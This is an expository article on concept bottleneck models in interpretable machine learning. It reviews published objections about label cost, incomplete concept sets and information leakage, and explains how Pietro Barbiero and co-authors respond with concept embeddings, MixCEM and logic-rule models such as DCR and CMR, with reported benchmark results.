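# Criticisms of concept bottleneck models and how Pietro Barbiero's work answers them

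## Concept bottleneck models and the published objections to them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first estimates which of a fixed list of properties an input has, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. The properties, called concepts, are things a person can name and check, such as "has black wings". An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to label through layers of numbers that people can't interpret, so a user who doubts its answer has little to check. With a CBM, the user can inspect the estimated concepts, correct any that are wrong, and have the model recompute its answer.

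Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Similar models had existed since at least 2009, but end-to-end networks soon surpassed them in accuracy, and it began to look as if models with readable concepts had to be less accurate.

One of Koh and colleagues' two test cases is grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Radiologists judge its severity from findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones, and Koh and colleagues used ten of these findings as concepts. A *concept encoder* turns the X-ray into ten numbers, one per finding. A *label predictor*, a much smaller network, turns those numbers into a grade from 0 to 3. If g is the encoder and f the predictor, the model's answer for an image x is f(g(x)). The other test case is Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs. For each photograph, the model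 has to pick one of 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts. It gives each concept a *concept score*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the concept is to be present.

Developers can train the encoder and the label predictor together or separately, and much of the later criticism depends on which they choose. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the label predictor learns separately from the concept values that human annotators recorded. *Sequential* training also starts with the encoder alone, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimize the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer chooses λ. When λ is small, training depends almost entirely on the label error, and when λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network.

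Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network that ignores concepts:

| Training | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts does not reduce accuracy in grading knee X-rays. In identifying birds, it lowers accuracy by several percentage points, and joint training recovers more than half of that loss. Koh and colleagues note that a joint model is free to modify its concepts in ways that help with the task, and critics objected to this freedom.

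Replacing a predicted concept with its true value at test time is an *intervention*. On the knee X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models gained the most once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because their label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true values. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist, so the gains assume a helper who makes no mistakes.

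Pietro Barbiero is a Swiss Postdoctoral Fellow at IBM Research in Switzerland, according to the conference tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning* (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). He works on networks that reason with human-readable concepts. He and his co-authors respond to the objections below by replacing single scores with vectors, replacing an unreadable label predictor with logic rules, and finding cheaper ways to get concept labels. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2023) has twelve authors, and *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2023) has ten.

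### The price of the labels

Every training example needs a label for every concept, as well as a task label, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. For CUB, this means about 1.3 million concept labels. The original collection had 312 attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers sometimes disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown.

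To clean this up, Koh and colleagues took a vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow photograph. The cleaned labels therefore describe the species and may be wrong about the photograph. For example, a photograph gets a leg-colour label even if the bird's legs are out of sight. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

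Concept labels can save enough training data to justify the expense of collecting them. On the knee X-rays, a sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network, and a doctor who is already reading a scan can note a bone spur with little extra effort. On the bird images, the CBM needed almost as much data as the standard network.

### Concepts that leave something out

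A more awkward problem is that the list of concepts may lack something the task needs. An animal classifier with concepts for fur and stripes but none for scales will struggle with reptiles, to adapt an example from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The formal condition uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write X for the input, C for the true concepts and Y for the label. A concept set is incomplete when

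I(Y; X | C) > 0.

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Suppose a person knows the true value of every concept but has not seen the picture. If seeing it would still help them predict the label, the quantity is above zero and the concepts are incomplete. Otherwise, the quantity is zero.

Whether CUB passes this test depends on which labels one uses. The voted labels give each species its own pattern of 112 answers, so the pattern determines the species and the quantity is zero. But when Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-photograph labels alone, the best one reached 37.5% accuracy on species, while widely used CBMs report more than 70%. They do not call their figure a ceiling, since the labels are noisy and an image can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, the gap is large, and some of the extra accuracy presumably comes from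 parts of the image that no concept describes.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal outside benchmarks, because labels are costly and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. When CUB is cut to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM names the right species 47.6% of the time. But Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that a predictor given the true values of 22 concepts still gets about 84% right, so many of the errors must come from concepts the encoder predicted wrongly.

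The obvious fix is a *side channel*, a direct route from the input to the label that carries whatever the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues suggested it but noted that it may also carry information about the listed concepts. If it does, then even after someone corrects one of those concepts, its old value still influences the label through the side channel.

### Scores that carry more than the concept

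CBMs use concepts so that a user can take "bone spur: 0.9" to be about a bone spur. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether this holds by reducing the knee model to one concept at a time. A single finding should predict the overall grade poorly. A baseline predictor given the true value of that one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBM, which has to pass everything it uses through one predicted concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Its error with the tenth concept alone was 0.44, close to the 0.42 it had with all ten.

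Predicting a concept well cannot make a model perform better than it would with the concept itself, so the number in the bottleneck must hold other information about the X-ray. Information in a concept's representation beyond whether the concept is present is usually called *leakage*.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training caused the problem, because the errors of independently and sequentially trained models stayed close to the baseline set by the true concept. Their figures for sequential training are slightly less reassuring. The sequential model had a lower error than that baseline in nine of ten cases and matched it in the tenth. The differences were as large as 0.09, while the variation between training runs was below 0.01.

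They also used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it affects a chosen output, to see where in the picture the concepts come from. For "leg color", maps from three different methods all failed to pick out the leg, and for "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the entire bird. This happened with both independent and joint training. They suspected, though, that existing saliency methods may be a poor fit for CBMs, and the maps alone are weak evidence.

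Saralajew and colleagues later avoided that doubt by building a CBM that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the part of the image that produced the score is known. When they trained this model on the voted labels, the patch behind a head concept lay near the head 80% of the time, but the patch behind a body concept lay near the body only 18% of the time. Most scores for bodies, wings and tails came from the head. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The suspicion about misplaced concepts was therefore right, at least for this model, and the voting caused much of the problem. All photographs of a species share the same voted labels, and a bird's head is an excellent clue to its species, so a model can predict every concept from the head.

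Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that careful training does not cure the leak. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and every 5, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their labels hold no information. They then froze the encoder and trained a label predictor to tell from the two concept scores whether a digit was odd or even. The predictor was right 69% of the time, while guessing would give 50% because half the digits were odd.

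This happens because the scores are graded. Every image gets a "no", but how firm the "no" is depends on where the image lies relative to the encoder's boundary between "no" and "yes". This boundary is crude, since the data contain no fours, but it is enough for the scores to preserve part of the layout of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component, the single direction along which the images differ most. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score, and that component alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The encoder was not trained on parity, but its scores retained some information about the images that the label predictor learned to use.

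Concepts can be predictive even when they don't mean anything. In a follow-up, the "concepts" were random cuts through the space of possible images. A hundred of them predicted whether a number was odd or even with 92% accuracy when using the graded scores, and 78% when using the true yes-or-no values.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this with a toy task simple enough to work out the right answer by hand. Each example has three independent hidden numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is whether at least two of the numbers are positive. The model gets only the first two concepts. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

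The two true concepts determine the label when they agree, but leave it at even odds when they differ. They differ in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of all positive–negative pairs can only be ranked by chance, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network given the true concept labels scored exactly that, while the joint CBM with the same two concepts scored 0.999. The CBM's accuracy was above 90%, although the two concepts alone allow at most 75% (the paper's appendix mistakenly puts this limit at about 83%). Its scores for the two concepts also contained information about the third, and either score alone predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

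Mahinpei and colleagues considered the natural remedies for leakage, including sequential training, which trains the encoder without the task labels. The digits experiment used this method, and its concept scores still leaked information, because graded scores reflect how the data is arranged, whatever the encoder was trained for.

Another idea is to add spare neurons, with no concept attached, to the bottleneck to hold the missing information. Later papers call this a *hybrid CBM*. The spare neurons have no labels, so they have to be trained jointly with the rest, and nothing in the loss function confines the missing concept to them. In the toy task, the spare neuron aligned with the third concept in only some runs, and the two labelled neurons still encoded part of that concept.

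The last remedy they tried is concept whitening, a 2020 method that removes the correlations between concept representations. But two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. For example, a number drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its square. The method also checks purity on a single number summarizing each concept, while the label predictor receives the full representation. In their test, every concept could still be predicted from every part of the representation after whitening.

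### Putting a number on the leak

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores to measure leakage. Their concepts-task leakage score takes the mutual information between a predicted concept and the label, subtracts the mutual information between the true concept and the label, and divides by the total uncertainty about the label. Negative results count as zero, because a concept that predicts the label less well than the true concept does is badly learned, not leaky. The second score measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. On this definition, the graded versions of Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts leak, but the yes-or-no versions don't, because whatever they reveal is already in their true values.

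When all of a model's concepts are set to their true values, the model can be less accurate than a predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight test settings, the concepts-task score's correlation with this accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score tracks a practical harm, though loosely in some settings. Incomplete concept sets leaked more than complete ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. Weighting the concepts more heavily reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

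However, a low score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for several designs and got nearly zero for one that predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. That design's concept scores are clean because its label prediction doesn't depend on them.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, restated the objection in its most general form. Training requires each component of the bottleneck to predict its concept but does not stop it from holding other information, so in the worst case a component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss. They left some known factors out of the concept list and measured what share of the remaining uncertainty about those factors the bottleneck removes. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot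 arm, a CBM removed 28% for a factor relevant to the label and 7% for an irrelevant one.

They then added a penalty for anything in a component that its concept doesn't account for. On MPI3D, the full-strength penalty reduced both figures to zero, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Nearly all of the original model's success had come from information outside its concepts. On CUB, with twelve groups of attributes as concepts, leakage fell only from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

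Researchers disagree about how to view such a loss. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard it as a bad thing, since the model should not have been using that information. Parisini and colleagues advise developers who cannot get better concepts to conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote both papers above with Barbiero, thinks this gives up too much, and offers as evidence a hybrid CBM with 22 concepts and 500 spare neurons. After ordinary joint training, correcting such a model's concepts barely helps. Espinosa Zarlenga made the corrections effective by adding a loss term that penalises wrong answers when every concept has its true value. The model reached 73.3% on CUB, against 47.6% for the independently trained CBM, and for each species about four of its five heaviest weights were the same as in that model. Users still cannot read what the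 500 spare neurons contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, arguing that any model with incomplete concepts can provide only partial explanations.

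## Concept embeddings and residuals as an answer to incomplete concept sets

When a list of concepts is incomplete, joint training tends to encode the missing information in the concept scores, which should represent only the listed concepts. Barbiero and his co-authors responded with the Concept Embedding Model (CEM), on which he and Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga are joint first authors. CEM represents each concept with a vector of numbers, called a *concept embedding*, which can hold more information than a single score. Users still see a score for every concept, but the label predictor receives the vectors.

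### Two vectors for each concept

CEM starts with an ordinary image network, which turns the picture into a list of numbers. For each concept, two small layers turn that list into two vectors: c⁺, for the case where the concept is present, and c⁻, for the case where it is absent. A scoring function takes both vectors and gives the probability p that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in proportion to p:

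ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

CEM joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end and passes them to a linear label predictor. Each vector commonly has 16 numbers, in which case the 112 concepts of CUB take up 1,792 numbers. It uses joint training.

A user intervenes by changing p. Suppose the model computes c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1) and p = 0.1 for "has white wings". The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are white sets p to 1, and the mixture becomes (2, 0). The correction replaces the concept's whole vector. In a hybrid CBM, which adds spare neurons to ordinary scores, the same correction would change only the concept's score and leave the spare neurons unchanged.

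Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also make random corrections during training, a technique they call RandInt. Each time the model processes an example, it sets each p to the concept's true value with probability 0.25. If the concept is present, the mixture is then exactly c⁺, so the label error adjusts c⁺ but not c⁻. The label predictor therefore learns from the same kind of input that a user's correction later produces. RandInt made CEM much more responsive to corrections, but not the other CBMs they tried.

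### How CEM performed

Some tests used deliberately incomplete concept sets. In an artificial task called Dot, each example has two hidden arrows. The concepts record whether each arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow. The label is whether the two hidden arrows point the same way as each other, which the concepts don't determine. In another task, based on CelebA's photographs of celebrities, eight yes-or-no attributes define up to 256 classes, but the model gets only six of them as concepts. On Dot, models with extra capacity in the bottleneck were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than single-score CBMs. On CelebA, CEM was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

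Hybrid CBMs had similar accuracy, so the extra capacity accounts for most of this gain. The case for CEM's design depends more on interventions. On CUB and CelebA, correcting a hybrid CBM's concepts had little effect on its accuracy, and after several corrections it was less accurate than even single-score CBMs. CEM's accuracy improved steadily as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected more concepts.

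They also introduced a *concept alignment score* to check whether a concept's vectors match its name. A clustering algorithm sorts the test images into groups using only the vectors for one concept. If H(C) is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and H(C | group) is the uncertainty that remains once the image's group is known, the score is

1 − H(C | group) / H(C),

averaged over all concepts and over different numbers of groups. It equals 1 when every group consists entirely of images with the concept or entirely of images without it. CEM matched or beat single-score CBMs on this measure, while hybrid CBMs scored up to 25% lower than CEM on Dot. The comparison is a little hard on the hybrids, because the representation tested for each concept included all the spare neurons, which the concepts share.

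Vectors can have a high alignment score and still leak a lot of information. The score measures how well they separate "present" from "absent", not what else they contain. On CUB, the voted labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so vectors that sorted birds purely by species would also score well, given enough groups. CEM's vectors do something like this. The vectors for "has white wings" form one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lie close together.

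Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on a random 25% of CUB's concepts, 28 in all, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from each model's bottleneck. The classifier was 94.33% accurate with CEM's bottleneck and 91.83% with the hybrid's. They take this as a sign that CEM's representations are more interpretable, but it also means that vectors named after 28 concepts contain a good deal of information about 84 others. Some of that information is harmless, since a bird with white wings is more likely to have a white tail, but the test can't separate such natural correlations from leakage.

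### Leakage that survives a correction

CEM computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from the image. The vector (2, 0) in the example above belongs to one photograph, and another white-winged bird might get (1.7, 0.6). Setting p to 1 selects c⁺ but does not remove the differences in c⁺ between images, and the label predictor can use those differences. Leakage therefore remains even after a user has corrected every concept.

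This can help when a few corrections are wrong. CEM handled them better than single-score CBMs did, and its designers suggest that even the vector for the wrong answer carries information about the label. Problems arise when the images no longer resemble the training data.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025), co-authored by Barbiero, tested this by adding "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. The noise cut an ordinary CBM's accuracy on CUB from 71.0% to 14.4%. With all its concepts corrected, the model reached 98.0% on both clean and noisy images, because setting every score to its true value leaves nothing from the noisy image in the bottleneck.

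The clearest demonstration comes from post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a network that is already trained. They exist with and without a residual, a side channel that adds information the concepts lack. These are the accuracies on CUB after every concept has been corrected:

| Post-hoc CBM | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Without residual | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| With residual | 88.1% | 50.3% |

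The corrected concepts are the same for clean and noisy images, so the loss of almost 38 points must come through the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect *leakage poisoning*. They also found it in CEM, which was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones in an incomplete task, even with all concepts corrected. A doctor who can still see the bone spurs in a grainy X-ray could correct every finding and still get a wrong grade from the model.

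### MixCEM: a fixed vector and an adjustable residual

Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), splits each of CEM's vectors in two. One part is a fixed vector that the model learns once and uses for every image. The other is a residual r(x) computed from the image x. For the "present" vector, the formula is

c⁺ = fixed⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x),

and the "absent" vector has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept score, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Concept scores tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so the formula shrinks the residual when it is least trustworthy.

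Training adds a loss term that penalizes wrong label predictions made from the fixed vectors alone, mixed according to the true concepts. This pushes as much information about the label as possible into the fixed vectors, which noise can't change. Training also drops residuals at random, so the label predictor learns to work without them.

On clean images, MixCEM is about as accurate as CEM. The table includes Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts:

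| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | CelebA, 6 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% | 24.2% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 35.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 34.9% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 35.6% |

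When CUB is cut to 22 concepts, the ordinary CBM loses more than 14 points and MixCEM loses only 2. MixCEM is worse than CEM at predicting the concepts themselves on all five tasks, but by about 2 points or less.

The larger difference appears when users correct concepts on noisy images. On AwA2 with nine concepts, correcting all of them raised MixCEM's accuracy from about 17% to about 84%, and its advantage over CEM on noisy images reached about 48 points. With the same corrections on clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was 98%. The 14-point gap must come from the residual, either because noise destroyed useful information in it or because misleading information got through. MixCEM also did better than CEM on blurred, shrunken and rotated images.

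One weakness of the scaling is that part of the residual can remain after a user corrects a concept. If the fixed "present" vector is (2, 0), the residual is (0.4, 0.6) and the predicted score is 0.1, then H(0.1) is about 0.47, so the model keeps 53% of the residual and c⁺ is about (2.21, 0.32). The label predictor receives this vector when the user sets p to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the correction as changing p only in the mixing step, so the original score still determines the size of the residual. If a programmer also recalculated the entropy from the corrected score, H(1) would be 0 and the entire residual would enter, whereas a noisy image calls for keeping it out.

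On either reading, the residual shrinks only when the model's score is uncertain, and it disappears only at p = 0.5. Correcting the concept does not remove it. If the model gives a score of 0.01 to a concept that is present, 92% of the residual remains. Users most need to correct confident mistakes like this. MixCEM reduces the risk by recalibrating its scores after training to make them less overconfident. But it recalibrates on a validation set that resembles the training data, and a model calibrated on clean images can still be overconfident on noisy ones.

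It is also hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the entropy scaling, because the ablation experiments don't remove it by itself. They vary the extra loss term, the random dropping of residuals, the recalibration and the random corrections. The extra loss term clearly matters, since corrections helped less on both clean and noisy images when its weight was small.

MixCEM's results were more mixed when backgrounds were misleading. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, each species' background changes between training and testing. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear against aircraft carriers in training and saunas in testing. With incomplete concepts, MixCEM beat every other model tested. With complete concepts and no corrections, ordinary CBMs did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds, probably because they had less opportunity to learn from the training backgrounds.

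### The dispute over benign leakage

CEM and MixCEM both accept some leakage in exchange for accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga went further in a 2026 paper, arguing that leakage need not be a fault. Barbiero commented on drafts of that paper but did not co-author it.

The argument depends on a definition of *benign leakage* that divides a concept's representation into a part that a correction changes and a residual that it doesn't. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold, at least approximately. The first is *sufficiency*, which means that the residuals contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. In the earlier notation, this is I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where R is the residuals. The second is *localization*, which means that the part a correction changes is as informative about the label as the true concept would be, given everything else. A user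 can then correct the concept without having to change the residual.

Sufficiency is the easier condition to train for. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealized assumptions, minimizing the label error with all concepts set to their true values also maximizes sufficiency. This label error is the extra loss term that made corrections effective in the hybrid CBM with 500 spare neurons, and CEM's random corrections approximate it. No practical loss term guarantees localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it tends to emerge anyway, because using the corrected value directly is simpler than encoding the same concept a second time elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this hypothesis, a network trained with the extra loss term but no concept loss became responsive to corrections, and the neurons used for the corrections came to predict their concepts with an AUC of 80.8%.

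The main evidence is the earlier comparison of that leaky hybrid with a leak-free, independently trained CBM on CUB with 22 concepts, where the hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy and the leak-free model 47.6%. They predicted concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the leak-free model. For each species, they shared an average of 4.31 of their five heaviest weights, close to the 4.45 shared by two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. A hybrid trained without the extra loss term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the leak-free one does.

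One answer is that the five heaviest weights are a small part of the leaky model. It has 500 spare neurons, and many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. The overlap shows that both models weight the same concepts heavily, but not how much a given prediction depends on them.

Missing concepts explain only part of the gap in accuracy between the leaky and leak-free models. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) got 84.9% accuracy from a linear classifier given the true values of 22 CUB concepts, so much of what the leak provides must be better evidence about concepts already on the list. Stronger evidence that the leak also covers missing concepts is that, after several corrections, the leaky model is more accurate than the leak-free model is with all 22 concepts corrected.

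Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the objection about unfamiliar images as legitimate but treats reliance on misleading cues as a problem of neural networks in general. That is a weak reply to leakage poisoning, since the post-hoc CBM recovered fully from the noise without a residual but not with one.

### When a correction makes things worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, again including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the definition of benign leakage does not guarantee what it was meant to. They proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

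For example, suppose the label is whether a bird has white wings, the model sometimes gets this concept wrong, and the residual contains a flag that is on exactly when the model does so. The label predictor can learn to reverse the concept whenever the flag is on, which makes its answers always right. If a user then corrects a wrong concept, the flag stays on because the correction doesn't change the residual. The label predictor reverses the corrected value, and a right answer becomes a wrong one.

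Training with all concepts corrected discourages this, but users rarely correct all of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, the models did slightly better once all 50 concepts had been corrected. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average label loss at some point rose above its level before any correction.

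That percentage counts every increase, however small. The largest increase averaged 0.0054. In models trained without the loss term, correcting all the concepts added 0.0198, nearly four times as much. These figures are also averages over many photographs, so they don't measure how badly a correction can go wrong for a single bird.

Verghese and colleagues propose another loss term for the intermediate steps. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and the term penalizes the model if the extra correction raises the label loss. The term cut the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%. The experiments covered only hybrid CBMs, so how often partial corrections harm CEM or MixCEM is still unknown.

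A different solution is to update the residual whenever a user corrects a concept. Marcou and colleagues do this by modelling the concepts and the residual together as a multivariate normal distribution, which includes the covariance between each pair of variables, a measure of how they vary together. If a concept and a residual variable each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, a correction that raises the concept's value by 4 raises the residual variable's expected value by 0.5 × 4 = 2. The model then converts the concepts and residual variables to zeros and ones before predicting the label, which leaves less room for leakage than graded scores would.

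With 20 residual variables, this model reached 68.2% on CUB with 22 concepts, compared with 64.8% for CEM and 49.0% for the same kind of model without a residual. (CEM's figure was 74.4% in the MixCEM experiments, so results from the two papers can't be compared directly.) Correcting all 22 concepts raised the model's accuracy above 90%. The linear classifier achieved less with the true concepts alone, so the residual was supplying information that the concepts lack.

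Updating the residual was not enough to keep corrections effective. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 variables and left out Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting concepts barely changed the accuracy. With the loss term, corrections worked about as well with 500 variables as with 20. The update also depends on the learned covariances. If the covariance between a concept and the residual is close to zero for an image, correcting that concept barely changes the residual.

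## Logic rules as an answer to unreadable predictions

Concept embeddings make CBMs more accurate, but they make the step from concepts to label harder to follow. The embedding for "yellow" might begin (2.3, 0.3, −3.5), and none of these numbers means anything on its own. Even a short decision tree becomes unreadable if it tests whether the third number for "yellow" is below −2. Barbiero and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier design, and in 2023 proposed the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) as a remedy. DCR uses the embeddings only to build a logic rule, then applies the rule to the concept scores, which people can read.

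### How DCR builds and applies a rule

DCR has two small networks for each possible label, and both take a concept's embedding as input. One network outputs the concept's relevance, which is 1 if the rule should include the concept and 0 if not. The other outputs the concept's sign, which is 1 if the concept has to be present and 0 if it has to be absent. The rule joins the relevant conditions with "and".

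In an example from the paper, the label is "banana" and the object is soft, yellow and not round:

| Concept | Score | Relevance | Sign | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (ignored) |
| Round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (must be absent, and is) |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (must be present, and is) |

The rule is "not round and yellow". An ignored concept counts as a condition that is met, so all three values are 1 and the answer is 1, which means banana.

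In practice, scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so DCR uses fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to such values. In the version used for most of the experiments, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is the smaller of the two values, and "a or b" is the larger. If "round" has a score of 0.1 and "yellow" 0.8, then "not round" is 0.9, and "not round and yellow" gives "banana" a score of 0.8.

The model produces a separate rule for each input. For an overview of the model, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules it produced on the training data and join them with "or".

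### What DCR achieved

The best-known test is adding handwritten digits. The training data consist of 30,000 pairs of images, each labeled with the sum of the two digits but not with the digits themselves. DCR had to learn the rules of addition and reached 97.4% accuracy, while four earlier systems that were given the rules reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. One of the rules DCR learned was that the sum is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8. Of the rules collected from 10,000 training examples, only one was wrong (3 and 6 make 8), and it occurred once.

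The model's concepts had no names, so the researchers had to work out which concept stood for which digit before they could read the rules. They also had to stop the model from encoding the digits in its embeddings, so they made it assign a single digit to each image and added a second label predictor that received only the digit probabilities.

DCR's largest gains over other readable models came on CelebA and on Dot, the task with hidden arrows, where its AUC was up to about 25% higher. In both tasks, the embeddings contain information that the concept scores lack.

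Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the collected rules may not match the model's exact reasoning, and that rules can become long when a task depends on many concepts. For predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, the average rule had 13.6 concepts, compared with 4.8 for rules from a decision tree. DCR also needs good concept embeddings.

### The choice of rule is a side channel

If the sign network outputs 0 instead of 1 for "yellow" in the banana example, the rule becomes "not round and not yellow". The object is yellow, so the second condition fails and the answer changes from 1 to 0, although no concept has changed. In both cases the user sees a short rule that fits the answer, but not why the model used it. If the relevance network outputs 0 for every concept, the answer is 1 for any object.

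Both networks work from the embeddings, so the choice of rule is a side channel through which leaked information can reach the label. DCR's lead on Dot shows this. Its rules always mentioned both concepts, so they looked complete, but the extra accuracy must have come from switching between rules.

### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

Debot, Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues (2024) limited this freedom in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a small rulebook during training, with at most 20 rules per label in the digit task and five in CelebA. In each rule, every concept is required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each new input, a network called the selector gives every rule a probability, and the model averages the rules' results, weighted by these probabilities. The selector still uses the image, but it can only weight rules already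 in the rulebook, and people can read the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model.

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with other designs. For the results in the second column of the table, they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The CelebA task here is to predict three attributes, and the task in the last column is to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, concepts missing | CelebA | Reviews |
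|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 97.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% | 83.7% |
| CEM | 92.4% | 92.9% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| DCR | 90.7% | 92.2% | 35.7% | 67.3% |
| CMR | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% | 85.1% |
| Network without concepts | 83.3% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 88.7% |

CMR is close to the best model in every column and far ahead of DCR on CelebA and the reviews. DCR's figure for digit sums is lower than in its own paper, which used a different set-up. On ten CUB species, all the models did poorly. CMR had an AUC of 0.60, the network without concepts 0.64, and DCR 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

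When Debot and colleagues corrected every digit concept, CMR got all the sums right, while DCR got 94.1% of them right. DCR's remaining errors must come from its rules, since the digits were correct. The comparison favours CMR, however, because in this test its selector received only the concept predictions, not the image.

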